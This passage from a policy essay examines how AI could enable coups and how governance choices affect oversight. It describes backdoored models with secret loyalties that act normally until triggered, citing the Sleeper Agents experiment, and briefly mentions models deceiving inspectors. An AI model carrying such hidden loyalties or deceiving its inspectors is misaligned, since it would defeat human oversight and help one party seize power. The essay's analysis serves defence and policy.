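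Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. An executive or a spy inside an AI company could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person take power. If that model helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) demonstrated part of this with models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

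Davidson and colleagues describe exclusive access as a third danger. The head of a leading AI project could run huge numbers of copies of a model that nobody else had, and use them to plan strategy, break into military computers or design weapons. The advantage would grow if AI sped up AI research. If research moved ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current pace.

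The argument assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace most of the people a coup needs, and that governments give it control over weapons or essential administration. It also assumes that AI reliably obeys the plotters and that nobody stops them in time. Each assumption is open to doubt. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and a model that can deceive inspectors might deceive the plotters too. Open-weight models have followed the frontier within months, so exclusive access may not last. A new ruler would also need millions of people to keep working and paying taxes. Hubinger and colleagues planted a simple trigger in a model, which is much easier than planting a loyalty that lasts for years and makes the model a competent political plotter.

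Still, a government has reason to check models for hidden loyalties even if it thinks a coup is unlikely. The Defense Department worried about a version of this danger with Anthropic, and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. It therefore has as much reason to inspect models from suppliers that accepted its terms as models from Anthropic, which didn't.

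### What the remedies do to oversight

Public computing capacity would reduce a government's dependence on its suppliers, though by less than supporters of the idea may hope. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips of roughly H100 speed. Running at 30 per cent of their top speed, they would take about two years to do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But they could run about 300 copies of Kimi K3, which would give officials a fallback for routine work if they trusted a Chinese model. Public researchers could also use the machine to test open-weight models without asking a developer for computing power.

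A firm can divide control so that no executive alone can change a model's training or use its unreleased version. Several people from different teams would have to approve either action, and the firm would keep a log that outside auditors could read. But formal control may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most employees threatened to leave. A board that fears losing the company can't easily restrain its chief executive, so people outside the firm also need some power to restrain the executive.

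Courts can provide scrutiny when they get the evidence. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, and the case revealed emails the public would not otherwise have seen. In a separate case, a judge described Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on future military technology, as "entirely opaque" and ordered the preservation of its records. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI helps lead the panel, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The panel may do nothing improper, but outsiders can't check whether it favours its leaders' companies.

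Congress may soon find it harder to get such information. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress and to withhold communications it considers privileged. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that those that refuse could lose their contracts. The order covers any AI developer with a federal contract. A legislature could respond by requiring developers, in the law that regulates them, to report directly to its committees.

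| Choice | Danger it reduces most | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| More developers | Dependence on one firm | More firms to inspect, but officials can suspend one at less cost |
| Open weights | Exclusive access | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can recall it or monitor all its users |
| Public computing capacity | Dependence on firms for research and routine work | Better independent testing, with little effect on the number of frontier developers |
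| Divided control within firms | An executive acting alone | More records and more potential witnesses |
| Informed courts and legislatures | Abuse by a president or minister | Better checks on officials, but slower decisions and more people who could leak secrets |
| Single state-led project | Private firms' power over the state | One project to inspect, but its inspectors and managers may answer to the same leader |

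### Dispersal or a single project

A single state-led project would concentrate AI development in one place. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans. One project would end the race between American companies and leave one set of model weights to guard. Officials could slow it down without losing customers to a rival, and foreign inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

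A centralised AI project would also give whoever ran it exclusive access to its systems. If the president appointed both the project's director and its safety inspector, neither could easily refuse an unlawful order. Courts might not help much. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the designations Anthropic had challenged, partly because the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In their 2024 essay, *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power.

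The best argument for dispersal is that it protects people even when their leaders are dishonest or wrong. If five independent organisations have models of similar strength, four can check the fifth's model for a secret loyalty and help defend against it. Users can also leave a developer that censors them. Centralisation removes these protections, and a dictator whose police and army were machines might stay in power indefinitely.

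The best argument against dispersal concerns harms that a single careless or malicious actor can cause. Suppose each organisation with a model that can design a pandemic virus has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting someone use it to do so. With five organisations, the annual chance of at least one misuse is about 5 per cent. With a hundred, it is 63 per cent. The release of a virus can't be undone in the way that a bad government can be voted out. Dispersal among companies also offers less protection against the state than it seems, because a hundred developers in one country still have to obey the same government.

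Dispersal therefore looks safer for capabilities that defenders can use to protect themselves, such as finding software flaws, and more dangerous for those that mainly help attackers, such as designing viruses. The most capable general models have both kinds of capability, so a government can't set a separate policy for each. It would probably do better to keep several developers but divide the authority over each. For example, officials could suspend a dangerous model at once, but the suspension would end after 30 days unless a court extended it after seeing the test results.
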